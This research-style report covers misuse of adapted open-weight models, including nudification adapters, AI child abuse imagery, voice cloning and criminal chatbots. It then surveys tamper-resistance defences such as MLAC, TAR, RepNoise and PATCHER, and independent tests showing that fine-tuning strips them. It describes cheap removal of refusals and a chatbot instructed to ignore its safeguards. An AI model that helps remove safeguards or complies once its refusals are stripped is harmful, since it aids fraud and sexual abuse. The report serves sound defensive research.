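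In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described one user with more than a dozen low-rank adapters for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress and one of America's top judges. The file names showed that the adapters were designed for a model used mainly to generate pornography, so their purpose is much clearer than that of most models in the 2025 count. The investigation did not establish how many people had used the adapters. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee has since written to Hugging Face to ask what it will do about such tools (2026).

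An audit by the non-profit AI Forensics comes closer to measuring use. It looked at Spaces, the part of Hugging Face where visitors can run a model without downloading it. *Unmoderated by Design* reports that 73% of the requests the group monitored were sexual, and that 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. It put the share that targeted a minor at 6.7%. The group also gave leading image editors an AI-generated picture of a woman and asked for a topless version. Seven of the top nine produced one, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

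The editors in this audit work from one photograph and an instruction, much as a language model can work from an example in the prompt, so users don't need a separate adapter for each victim. If people who once trained a model on 20 pictures switch to these editors, counts of low-rank adapters will miss a growing part of the problem.

### Sexual images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity with legal permission to examine child sexual abuse material, has tracked AI-generated images since early 2023. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) records 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos for 2025, including 3,443 videos, up from 13 the year before. Analysts placed 65% of the AI-generated videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos they saw that year. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports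 that the charity found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts had recorded the details.

The trend is less smooth than these comparisons suggest. Images and videos together rose by only 14% in 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). That implies a total of about 7,000 in 2024, nearly all still images. The number of still images therefore fell by about a third in 2025, before rising sharply in 2026. Offenders may have moved from pictures to video and then made more of both, or analysts may have come across different collections. The figures count only what the charity found and assessed. AI material is still a small share of all the abuse imagery it deals with.

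These counts are also likely to be too low, because more realistic fakes are harder to identify. Analysts can often tell that an image is synthetic only because they recognise the child and know that the event never took place. A realistic image of a child they don't know may be counted as a photograph.

This harm is linked to quick adaptation more directly than most. On one dark web forum in December 2025, the charity's analysts found 202 separate models, some trained to reproduce the faces of identified abuse victims, child actors and young sports stars. They have also found free low-rank adapters trained on pictures of a woman they call Olivia, whose abuse ended when she was eight and who is now in her twenties. Casper and colleagues say modified open-weight image generators are the most common tools for making this kind of material. Offenders on some dark web forums warn each other against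 using models that run on a company's servers, because the company could trace the user, and a few forums ban people who use such models.

Cases in schools show the harm to particular children most clearly. In Spain in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and investigators identified 11 boys as having made or spread the images. In South Korea in 2024, fake sexual images circulated in more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions, and over 80% of the people arrested were teenagers. The charity's accounts of these cases don't identify the models behind the apps, but the teenagers needed no skill in machine learning because somebody else had already done any adaptation.

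Reports from children themselves are also rising. Report Remove, a British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. By the end of June, 268 reports involving suspected fakes had been confirmed as child sexual abuse material. The "suspected fakes" category covers any faked or manipulated picture, so some may have been made with ordinary editing software.

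The charity also argues that synthetic material increases the risk that viewers will go on to abuse children in person. It cites a 2021 survey in which 37% of respondents said they had sought contact with a child after viewing abuse material. The survey predates these image generators and can't separate the effect of the material from the interest that led people to look for it. Children whose faces appear in the images are harmed whether or not viewers go on to abuse children in person.

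### Cloned voices

Modern voice cloning is closer to in-context learning than to fine-tuning. VALL-E, which Microsoft researchers presented in January 2023, learned from 60,000 hours of speech to continue a recording in the same voice. Given three seconds of a stranger talking and a new sentence, it produces the sentence in the stranger's voice, so the person needs to have said very little in public. Microsoft published the paper but not the model.

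In March 2024, OpenAI described Voice Engine, which could imitate a speaker from a 15-second sample, but limited access to a small group of partners because of the risk of misuse. The partners had to agree not to impersonate anyone without consent.

Microsoft's VibeVoice shows how hard it is to withdraw a model after release. The company published it on 25 August 2025 as a research tool that could generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between four speakers. Eleven days later, Microsoft reported in a notice in *VibeVoice* (2025) that people had used it "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It disabled the whole project page "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible", and later restored the page without the speech-generation code. But the page still links to a set of the speech model's weights, and other people had already copied the code. A smaller model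 released in December came with preset voices, and users had to contact Microsoft for a custom one. The notice is rare first-hand evidence that misuse followed an open release, though it doesn't describe what people did or whom they harmed.

Official fraud figures measure the harm from AI much more broadly. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre, lists 22,364 complaints involving AI, about 2% of all complaints, and losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses. Most of the money, $632 million, went to investment scams. "Distress" scams, in which the caller imitates a relative in trouble, account for just over $5 million, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that business email fraud using AI-written messages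 or cloned voices cost more than $30 million, out of about $3 billion for all business email fraud.

Cloned voices therefore account for a small part of recorded fraud. The FBI figures may well be too low, because victims may never learn that a voice was cloned. Only $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams was confirmed as AI-assisted. iTnews suggests this is because most victims fail to recognise AI's role, but many of the other scams may have involved no AI. The figures also don't separate fraud that used an open-weight model on the criminal's own computer from fraud that used a commercial service.

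The cloned voices that investigators have traced have tended to come from companies that have records. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. Analysts linked the recording to ElevenLabs, a commercial voice service, which suspended the account responsible. The US communications regulator fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million. In Hong Kong around the same time, an employee of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call with what appeared to be senior colleagues. The police described the colleagues as deepfakes, but public accounts don't identify the models the fraudsters used.

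### Recognising faces and military targets

Police forces and private companies have for years used face recognition that needs only one photograph of a stranger to start a search. The American company Clearview AI can offer this because it has already collected so many pictures from the internet. Its software matches a customer's photograph to the nearest stored faces, much as a prototypical network finds the nearest class average. When the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024, it said the collection held more than 30 billion photographs.

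The best-known harm from deployed face recognition comes from mistakes, not malicious users. Detroit police arrested and jailed Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft of watches he had not committed, after software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a blurred image from a shop camera. The case doesn't show that few-shot methods made wrongful arrests more likely, because the police could already search a large database of licence photographs.

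Research on military targets mostly uses a few public datasets. A common one is MSTAR, a collection of radar images of ten types of ground vehicle, such as tanks and armoured carriers, which US defence agencies gathered in the 1990s. In a typical few-shot test, the network trains on some of the vehicle types and then gets a handful of images of the others. All the images come from the same radar and similar terrain, so these tests have the same weakness that Galan-Cuenca and colleagues measured in ordinary image benchmarks. A high score shows that a network can tell one parked vehicle from another in that collection, but it is weak evidence that the network could identify camouflaged vehicles seen by a different sensor.

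Fielded military systems have tended to rely on large amounts of data rather than a few examples. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from drone crews, had collected two million hours of footage that could train AI models. Some drones in the war do follow a target from a single view, but the pilot first recognises the target and marks it on the screen, so the software only has to track it. This doesn't rule out classified few-shot systems, but the published papers can't show that any army has one in service.

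### Altering photographs to protect them

Some researchers have tried to protect people by changing their photographs so that a model can't learn from them. The changes, called protective perturbations, are too small to notice easily. A well-known version, Anti-DreamBooth (Van Le et al., 2023), is named after DreamBooth, a method for fine-tuning an image generator on a few pictures of one subject.

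Write x for the original photographs and δ for the changes to their pixels. Someone who fine-tunes a generator on the altered pictures x + δ ends up with weights θ(δ). The method looks for the changes that make the resulting model as bad as possible at reproducing the real person:

maximise L(θ(δ), x), with no pixel changing by more than η

Here L is the generator's loss and η is the limit that keeps the changes hard to see. The problem has the same nested loops as MAML, but the outer loop has the opposite aim. The inner loop simulates the misuser's fine-tuning, and the outer loop adjusts the pixels to make it fail. An exact solution would require training a model to completion for every small adjustment, so Van Le and colleagues alternate between a few training steps on a stand-in model and a few adjustments to the pixels.

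The protection worked well in tests, where generators fine-tuned on the altered photographs produced distorted faces or faces that no longer resembled the person. It weakened as the share of unaltered pictures in the training set rose, a serious limitation for anyone whose friends, employer or school has already put photographs of them online.

Anti-DreamBooth has held up poorly against people who try to get round it. Hönig and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested it and two similar tools, Glaze and Mist. They found that simple, widely available image processing defeated all three, and human judges confirmed that the resulting imitations were good. They studied the imitation of artists' styles rather than faces, so the result may not carry over exactly, but there is no obvious reason the tools would protect faces better.

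Misusers also have the advantage of acting later, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues pointed out in 2021 about Fawkes, a tool that alters photographs to confuse face recognition. A person has to choose the alteration when posting a picture and can't update copies that others have saved. Someone who collects those copies can wait for a newer model that the alteration doesn't affect. Protective perturbations can deter a casual misuser with a standard program, but they give little security against someone willing to wait.

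### Language models

The first widely known case of a language model adapted to be offensive was a stunt by Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher who makes videos. In June 2022, he fine-tuned the open-weight model GPT-J on more than three years of posts from 4chan's politics board, a forum notorious for racism. He then used automated accounts to post the output of the new model, GPT-4chan, on the same board, about 15,000 messages in a day. He also published the weights on Hugging Face, which first restricted and then disabled access, but others had copies by then. The episode showed that one person could use an open model to produce abuse in large volumes. The harm is harder to estimate because the forum was already full of similar messages.

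In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions about military matters. Meta's licence prohibited military use. The researchers trained the model, called ChatBIT, on only about 100,000 military dialogues, and their paper described a research system. The paper is good evidence that researchers connected to an army found an open model worth adapting, but it doesn't show that soldiers used ChatBIT or that it gave them anything they lacked.

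Criminals have advertised their own chatbots since 2023, when WormGPT, reportedly built on GPT-J, appeared on hacking forums. In 2025, Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks examined two newer products that used the WormGPT name. One was Grok, a closed model from xAI, with instructions to ignore its safeguards. The other ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people fine-tune open models for malicious tasks. Outsiders can't easily confirm how much of such a chatbot's behaviour comes from changed weights and how much from its instructions. Simonovich's findings show that criminals were selling access to adapted models, but not that buyers committed more or worse crimes with them.

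An attack on Ukrainian officials in July 2025 provides firmer evidence of use. Ukraine's computer emergency team found malicious software that used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight programming model from Alibaba, to write commands for the infected computer. The team linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military hacking group. The attackers sent ordinary text prompts to a hosted copy of the model, so they did not need to fine-tune it.

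A month later the security company ESET announced what it believed was the first AI-powered ransomware, a prototype that researchers at New York University had uploaded to a malware-scanning site during testing. The prototype used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. The code was real and the method worked, but there were no victims. If the university had not explained where the prototype came from, it might still be listed as a criminal incident.

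The Internet Watch Foundation's March 2026 report also described chatbots on the open web that act out the sexual abuse of children with their users. Some of these chatbots also displayed AI-generated abuse images. The report doesn't identify the underlying language models, so the chatbots may run on fine-tuned open models, closed models with permissive instructions, or both.

### Use on private machines

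Someone who runs an adapted model at home leaves no record with its developer. Casper and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to study how open-weight models spread and what people do with them. The Internet Watch Foundation expects that many more models have been fine-tuned for abuse than it can find, because offenders keep them offline or exchange them over encrypted networks. But it can see some of the demand, because some forum threads about sharing such models have drawn tens of thousands of views.

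Known cases are a biased sample. A company that runs a closed model can search its logs, find misuse and publish a report, while the developer of an open-weight model usually learns of misuse only when a victim, a journalist or the police discover it. If closed models appear in more reported incidents, that may be because their owners can detect more of the misuse. A developer's statement that it has heard of no misuse of its open model is very weak evidence that none occurred.

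Even a complete list of incidents wouldn't show how much of the harm people could have done without adapted models. People made fake nudes with Photoshop long before image generators, as Hawkins and colleagues note, and fraudsters imitated relatives on the phone without cloning their voices. Adapted models have most plausibly added harm where clearly more people commit the abuse or it clearly takes less skill, as with schoolchildren who make convincing fakes of their classmates.

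A lack of reports is also stronger evidence that a harm is rare when people would be likely to notice it. Fraud victims have a reason to complain when their money disappears, and people would notice a chemical attack even if nobody discovered that a model had helped. But a woman whose colleague makes fake nudes of her on his own laptop may never find out.

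## Can a model be trained to resist harmful adaptation?

A little fine-tuning can undo refusal training, so since 2023 researchers have been looking for weights that are a bad starting point for a chosen harmful task but a good one for everything else. This reverses the aim of MAML, which is to find weights that adapt quickly to new tasks, because even a long run of harmful training should achieve little.

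Henderson and colleagues use "task blocking" for training a model to resist harmful adaptation, and call the resulting models "self-destructing". Ideally, a misuser would find the blocked model no easier to adapt than random weights, by the measures they propose. They came close to this with a very small model. Independent testers have found that the best methods for large language models delay a misuser by several hundred training steps, and some of these methods considerably reduce the model's general ability.

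### Meta-learned adversarial censoring

Henderson and colleagues' algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), needs labelled examples of two tasks, one to keep and one to block. The model has a shared body, which turns text into numbers, and a small output layer for each task. Training uses an inner and an outer loop, as in MAML.

In the inner loop, the program plays the part of the misuser. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for K steps and keeps the weights from each step. It then measures how badly each of these K versions does on fresh examples of the harmful task, which gives the losses h₁ to h_K. It also measures d, the loss of the original model on the desired task. The outer loop then moves the original weights θ:

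θ ← θ − η ∇(d − (1/K) Σₖ hₖ)

Here η is the step size. The harmful losses have a minus sign, so the update lowers d and raises the loss that a misuser would face after fine-tuning. As an example with invented numbers, suppose d is 0.60 and the harmful losses after four simulated steps are 0.68, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.42, which average 0.55. The expression in brackets is then 0.05. A change in the weights that raised d to 0.62 and the average harmful loss to 0.65 would lower the expression to −0.03. The algorithm would therefore favor this change, even though it makes results on the desired task slightly worse, because it raises the loss on the harmful task after fine-tuning.

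The simulated misuser also improves from cycle to cycle. A separate update adjusts the harmful task's output layer and the step size of the simulated fine-tuning to minimize the harmful losses. Without this update, the model might only learn to resist a weak misuser.

MLAC also corrects for a problem in tasks with two possible answers. A classifier that is always wrong has a very high loss, but a misuser can swap its answers and be right every time. Before computing the harmful loss, MLAC rescales the simulated misuser's predictions in the way that most favours the misuser, so training the model to reverse the labels brings no benefit.

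### The biography experiment

Henderson and colleagues tried MLAC on BERT-tiny, a language model thousands of times smaller than typical chat models today. They used a public collection of professional biographies labeled with each person's profession and gender. The model had to remain able to identify a person's profession but become unable to learn to identify their gender. They chose these two tasks mainly as a demonstration, but noted that a government could use a similar classifier to pick out members of a persecuted minority.

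After 50,000 training cycles, they acted as a misuser and tried to teach the blocked model to recognise gender. They ran 50 fine-tuning trials with different settings, kept the best, and repeated the search with six random seeds and different samples of data. They chose the settings using the full evaluation set, a large advantage that a misuser with only a handful of examples would not have.

The blocked model learned the gender task about as poorly as a randomly initialised network, whatever the number of examples. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning in the inner loop was enough to produce this result, even when misusers trained for up to 1,000 steps. An older method, which removes information about the harmful task without simulating fine-tuning, made no visible difference once the misuser had fine-tuned the model. The simulation therefore seems essential.

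There is less evidence that the blocked model remains useful. With few examples, it learned to identify professions better than ordinary BERT-tiny did, but MLAC had already trained it on that task. Henderson and colleagues left open whether such a model could still learn useful tasks that its developer hadn't thought of, and enabling those tasks is the main reason to publish weights.

The developer also has to name the harmful task in advance and collect examples of it, some of which are dangerous to collect. Gender recognition, which has two answers and a clear score, is easier to specify than help with a crime, which a language model can give in many ways. Henderson and colleagues called for tests with larger models and stronger misusers, and warned that developers might trust the mechanism too much.

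### TAR

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the idea to a language model with eight billion weights. They found that MLAC's goal, raising the misuser's loss as far as possible, worked badly at this size. The model learned to make the loss rise sharply during the first few steps of simulated fine-tuning, but the loss stayed low at later steps, so a misuser could have overcome the safeguard by fine-tuning for longer.

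Part of the trouble is that a language model's loss has no upper limit. The loss on a word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that word, so it grows without bound as p approaches zero. Training to maximise this loss can therefore keep improving its objective by making the model more and more wrong in one place, and may become unstable. Tamirisa and colleagues' method, TAR (tampering attack resistance), instead maximises entropy, which means spreading the probability as evenly as possible over all possible next words. With a vocabulary of four words, entropy reaches its maximum when each word has a probability of 25%, and training can't raise it further. With this objective, the defence eventually held throughout the simulated fine-tuning.

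TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal states when it reads text on the dangerous subject. It then runs 750 outer steps against simulated fine-tuning runs of 64 steps each. The objective is

minimise λ₁ · E[T(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · R(θ)

where attack(θ) stands for the weights after one of the simulated runs and E is the average over them. T is low when the tampered model's predictions on dangerous text are close to uniform. R protects ordinary ability, by adding the usual prediction loss on harmless text to a penalty for changes in the model's internal states on that text. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two. TAR uses the same shortcut as the cheaper version of MAML and leaves out the second derivatives.

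Tamirisa and colleagues tested the resulting model with multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge, as a proxy for knowledge of weapons. Random guessing would get 25% right. They tampered with the model in up to 26 ways, mostly with 500 steps of fine-tuning, and averaged the scores. The table shows percentages of correct answers.

| Blocked subject | Undefended model | TAR before tampering | TAR after tampering | General knowledge, undefended and with TAR |
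|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 and 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 and 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 and 60.7 |

After the same tampering, a model protected by the best rival defence scored 61.3% on biosecurity, so TAR worked far better than earlier defences in these tests. But TAR also lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a large loss for a developer whose model competes on such scores.

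TAR was less successful at protecting refusals. After tampering, the model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for an ordinary safety-trained model, and its conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3. Its protection of knowledge also varied when the tampering differed from the kinds simulated in training. Tamirisa and colleagues thought later work could easily patch such gaps.

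### Representation noising

A different approach tries to destroy the information that harmful fine-tuning would build on. Cao and colleagues' probes had found that models whose refusals had weakened still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, and similar evidence suggests that safety training mostly covers harmful abilities over. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, therefore trained a model so that its internal states on harmful text look like random noise. Their method, RepNoise, minimises

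harmless loss + α · (distance from noise) − β · harmful loss

The first term preserves the model's ordinary ability. The third makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers, but on its own it leaves the underlying structure intact, so fine-tuning soon recovers the behaviour. The second disrupts that structure in every layer of the network.

Rosati and colleagues use four conditions for calling a model immunised:

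- Harmful fine-tuning takes many more steps than before.
- The model keeps its ordinary abilities.
- The protection covers harmful examples that the developer didn't have.
- The model can still learn harmless tasks about as quickly and as well.

MLAC's experiment had tested the first and only parts of the others.

Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary Llama-2 chat model on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers. Its harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.05 to as much as 0.74. A model defended with RepNoise never scored above 0.13. Extra safety training gave no protection, with scores of 0.74 or more after tampering. The researchers report that RepNoise did not reduce general ability and that the model could still learn harmless tasks. They claimed protection only where the misuser's data resembled the data used for the defence, and acknowledged that more aggressive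 fine-tuning could overcome it.

### Image models

Image generators need such protection at least as much as language models, given how many people have adapted them to make fake nudes. Tamirisa and colleagues note that Deng and others extended MLAC's approach to small image classifiers and generators in a method called SOPHON. Casper and colleagues list Zheng and Yeh's IMMA, which protects text-to-image generators, among methods that train under simulated tampering. IMMA's inner loop fine-tunes the generator on a concept the developer wants to block, such as an artist's style, and its outer loop changes the weights to be released to make that fine-tuning fail. Zheng and Yeh tested IMMA against several popular ways of adapting a generator, including low-rank adaptation.

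IMMA's training loops resemble those of Anti-DreamBooth, but IMMA alters the model rather than the photographs. This suits people whose pictures are already widely available online, because they don't have to do anything. However, a developer can train a model to resist adaptation to a list of styles or celebrities much more easily than to the face of every schoolgirl who might be targeted. Immunisation also does nothing to prevent misuse of older generators that people have already downloaded.

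### Slower training and deliberate collapse

Another proposal, made by Rosati and other researchers in 2025, is to lock open-weight models by "spectral deformation", which distorts a model's weights so that further training becomes very slow but its answers stay the same. The spectrum of a weight matrix is the set of factors by which it stretches its inputs in different directions, and the speed of training depends on how unequal such factors are.

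To see why, suppose the loss is ½(100u² + v²), where u and v are two weights. The loss curves 100 times more sharply along u than along v. A training step of size s multiplies u by 1 − 100s and v by 1 − s. If s is above 0.02, u grows in magnitude at every step and training diverges. If s is 0.01, u reaches its best value in one step, but v shrinks by only 1% per step and takes about 460 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. If the curvature were 1 in both directions, a single step of size 1 would bring both weights to their best values.

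This kind of distortion affects only how fast training converges. It doesn't remove the harmful solution, so someone who has the weights and understands the distortion can look for a training method that corrects for it. If the distortion affects the whole model, it also slows down a hospital or small firm that fine-tunes the model for a good purpose.

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen defences into two strategies, "anchoring" and "self-destruction". Anchoring tries to stop harmful training from working. It includes TAR, RepNoise and MLAC, although MLAC's inventors called their models "self-destructing". Self-destruction lets harmful training work but makes it wreck the rest of the model, leaving the misuser with a model that complies with every request but is too damaged to be useful.

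One such method, CTRAP, simulates a single step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error message. SDD trains the model to answer harmful questions with fluent text on an unrelated harmless subject, in the hope that removing this behaviour through further training will also damage the model's general ability to follow instructions. SEAM adjusts the weights so that training the model to give harmful answers also makes its harmless answers worse. All of them depend on a link between harmful and harmless behaviour that the misuser's training may weaken.

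### Independent tests

The developers of these methods tested them against fine-tuning runs they chose themselves. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined RepNoise and TAR using the developers' published models. Henderson, who had helped invent MLAC, was one of the researchers.

A re-test of RepNoise used the original code, data and settings, but let the order of the training examples vary at random between runs. At two strengths of fine-tuning that RepNoise had reportedly withstood, the worst of five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. Removing the randomness reproduced the published result. A misuser can repeat a run several times and keep the model that works, so a defence that usually holds gives much less security than one would expect from its average score.

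TAR also failed in some runs when Qi and colleagues repeated the original tests with different random seeds. Other small changes, such as using different software for the same kind of fine-tuning or slightly rewording the test prompt, also affected the results. Qi and colleagues found that dangerous information that models had supposedly unlearned was often still in the models and easy to recover. The tests were fair because they mostly used the kinds of tampering that the developers had claimed their safeguards could resist. Qi and colleagues describe TAR as claiming resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, whereas Tamirisa and colleagues claim hundreds in the current version of their paper.

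Casper and colleagues estimated in a March 2026 review that the strongest resistance confirmed by outside testers lasts for around several hundred steps of harmful fine-tuning. Many refusal and unlearning methods fail after dozens of steps. Developers, however, often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. A training step usually uses several examples, so the difference in units explains only part of the gap.

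*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison so far, subjected 21 open-weight language models to nine kinds of tampering. Some imitated a customer who accidentally weakens a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless data, while others imitated someone deliberately misusing the model. For each combination of model and method, the researchers used 40 trials to search for the most damaging version of the method. A program then scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how far they complied and how specific and convincing they were.

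The researchers counted tampering only if it left the model useful, meaning that its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than a tenth. Without such a limit, a search for the highest harmfulness score can select a model that complies with every request but retains little knowledge. In one case, unrestricted fine-tuning cut a model's general score from 59% to 18%.

Even with this limit, worst-case harmfulness was above 0.74 for all 21 models. Five of them were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with defences added by other researchers. The undefended original reached 0.88. TAR lowered this by 0.12, the largest improvement among the defended versions, but the TAR version's general score before any tampering was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the original. About 0.08 of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. Someone seeking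 to misuse a model would be better off with the undefended Llama, which is just as easy to download.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves. No defence withstood the full set of tests while preserving the model's abilities. Two defences cut the Llama models' general ability scores from 0.38–0.46 to below 0.10, and average harmfulness after malicious tampering was still at least 0.70. Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test, where harmfulness reached 0.88 in a model with 32 billion weights and 0.93 in one with 70 billion.

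The harmfulness score doesn't measure whether the answers are correct or would help anyone commit a crime. Nearly all the models had eight billion weights or fewer, and TamperBench concentrated on defences meant to preserve refusals. But an unlucky choice of test is unlikely to explain the repeated failures, since the search covered many kinds of tampering.

A model that resists fine-tuning could still be misused. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that someone who runs a model privately can also manipulate its prompts or internal states without changing any weights, often with fewer resources than fine-tuning requires.

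### Why resistance wears off

Zloczower and colleagues offer a general explanation for these failures. As with altered photographs, the misuser acts second, and can see the released weights before deciding how long to train. All fifteen defences they examined assume some limit on the misuser. For example, a defence may protect the model only against changes up to a certain size, or only against a short simulated run. Once training carries the weights beyond that limit, the defence stops working.

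A May 2026 study tested this by letting the misuser fine-tune for longer, with no other advantage. It applied six defences to four chat models and fine-tuned each defended model at three strengths, for a total of 72 runs. Each run made three passes through the same 9,000 harmful examples, taking 3,375 steps, and the study measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during the run.

All 72 models were more harmful after fine-tuning than at release. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372, with individual rises ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. With the strongest fine-tuning, the six defended versions of Llama-3.1 finished between 0.515 and 0.527, while the undefended model finished at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, at about the same stage as in the undefended model, so many of the defences hardly delayed the rise.

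There were exceptions. One defence, VAA, kept the harmfulness of the model Zephyr below 0.07 in every run. But the defended Zephyr was much less able from the start, answering 42.5% of general questions correctly compared with 66.4% for the undefended one. On another model with VAA, harmfulness rose to 0.241 by the end of the strongest run, but general ability fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, so the misuser gained little overall.

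CTRAP's trap worked less well. On Zephyr, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while general ability fell only from 57.4% to 50.1%. With a defence called Vaccine on Llama-2, the fine-tuned model was both more harmful and more able than the released one, because the harmful training repaired some of the damage the defence had done.

Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once, with a single source of harmful data, and didn't test RepNoise or TAR. They also stopped at three passes, so their results don't show whether VAA would still have protected Zephyr under longer training. Since someone misusing a model can always add another pass, a useful report on a defence would show how harmfulness and ability change as training continues, for both defended and undefended models.

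### Longer rehearsals

If defences fail because the fine-tuning attacks simulated during training are too short, a developer could make them longer. But TAR simulates a new attack for every update of the defence, so attacks of several hundred steps soon require too much compute. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026) presents a way around this called PATCHER.

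PATCHER fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records δ, the total change in its weights. It then uses the same δ for up to 1,000 updates of the defence, each of which reduces

½ L(θ + δ) + ½ L(θ)

Here L is the loss on safe answers. The first half trains the model to stay safe after the harmful change has been added to its weights, and the second half trains it to stay safe as released. After these updates, the program computes a new δ. It runs the whole cycle 15 times.

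The main tests used a small model with 1.5 billion weights. After harmful fine-tuning on data similar to that in the rehearsals, the model with PATCHER complied with 18.2% of the requests in one test set, compared with 56.0% for a model with ordinary safety training. In two other sets, the rates were 18.1% compared with 38.8%, and 26.5% compared with 58.6%. TAR did much worse than ordinary safety training, with the model complying with 91.2% of requests in the first set. The model with PATCHER kept its accuracy on the school mathematics problems mixed into the fine-tuning data. Training with PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times with the two stages running in parallel on more processors.

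The protection was much weaker when the harmful data came from an unfamiliar source. With one such dataset, compliance on the first test set was 71.4%, compared with 76.1% without PATCHER. The protection also weakened as the misuser's dataset grew. Rehearsals of 50 steps gave little protection and 300 gave much more, but the gains diminished beyond that.

The mathematics behind PATCHER suggests that length alone won't be enough. The defence relies on a simplified estimate of how changing the released weights would affect the model after tampering. For small training steps of size η, the relative error of this estimate is at most about

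η [a · T + b · (T − t)]

where T is the number of steps the misuser takes, t is the number in the rehearsal, and a and b depend on how sharply the losses curve. Lengthening the rehearsal until t equals T removes the second term. The first keeps growing with T, however long the developer rehearses. This is only an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't prove that the defence must fail. But it fits Zloczower and colleagues' finding that patience tends to favour the misuser.

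MLAC trained a model against 16 simulated fine-tuning steps, and the model then resisted 1,000 real ones, but this success now seems due to the tiny model and simple task. PATCHER's results are the most encouraging for long fine-tuning runs, but outside researchers still need to test them as they did those of RepNoise and TAR.

### Does a higher price help?

Casper and colleagues accept that anyone can undo any safeguard in the weights with enough fine-tuning on enough data. A common objection is that building such safeguards is therefore wasted effort, because a determined person will always win. The usual reply is that security has never had to be perfect. People buy burglar-resistant safes, an example Qi and colleagues mention, even though some are rated to resist an expert with common tools for only 15 minutes.

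The comparison is imperfect because a fifteen-minute delay helps a shop by giving the police time to respond to an alarm, whereas someone with a downloaded model on a private computer can work all week uninterrupted. Delay therefore protects a model only if it requires the misuser to have more money, equipment or skill.

Undoing a model's safeguards has so far cost very little. In 2023, removing GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals cost less than $0.20. Casper and colleagues estimate that even if a model withstood thousands of fine-tuning steps, the tampering might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Even a hundredfold increase from $0.20, which would be an impressive research result, would raise the price to only $20. That might deter a curious teenager, but it would hardly deter a fraudster who hopes to steal thousands of dollars.

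Suppose a much better defence raised the price of removing a model's refusals to $2,000. Many individuals would give up, but only one has to pay. If that person publishes the modified model and 10,000 people download it, the cost per user falls to 20 cents. Casper, in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted some 7,000 such models on Hugging Face. A defence of refusals would have to raise the price beyond what any volunteer would spend, and developers of comparable models would have to adopt it too.

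The reply is stronger where people can't share the work of adapting a model. A stalker who wants a generator to depict one particular woman has to adapt it to her, because probably nobody else has already done so. If immunisation made every such adaptation take several days and cost $200, it would probably prevent a lot of abuse, provided that unprotected generators fell out of use.

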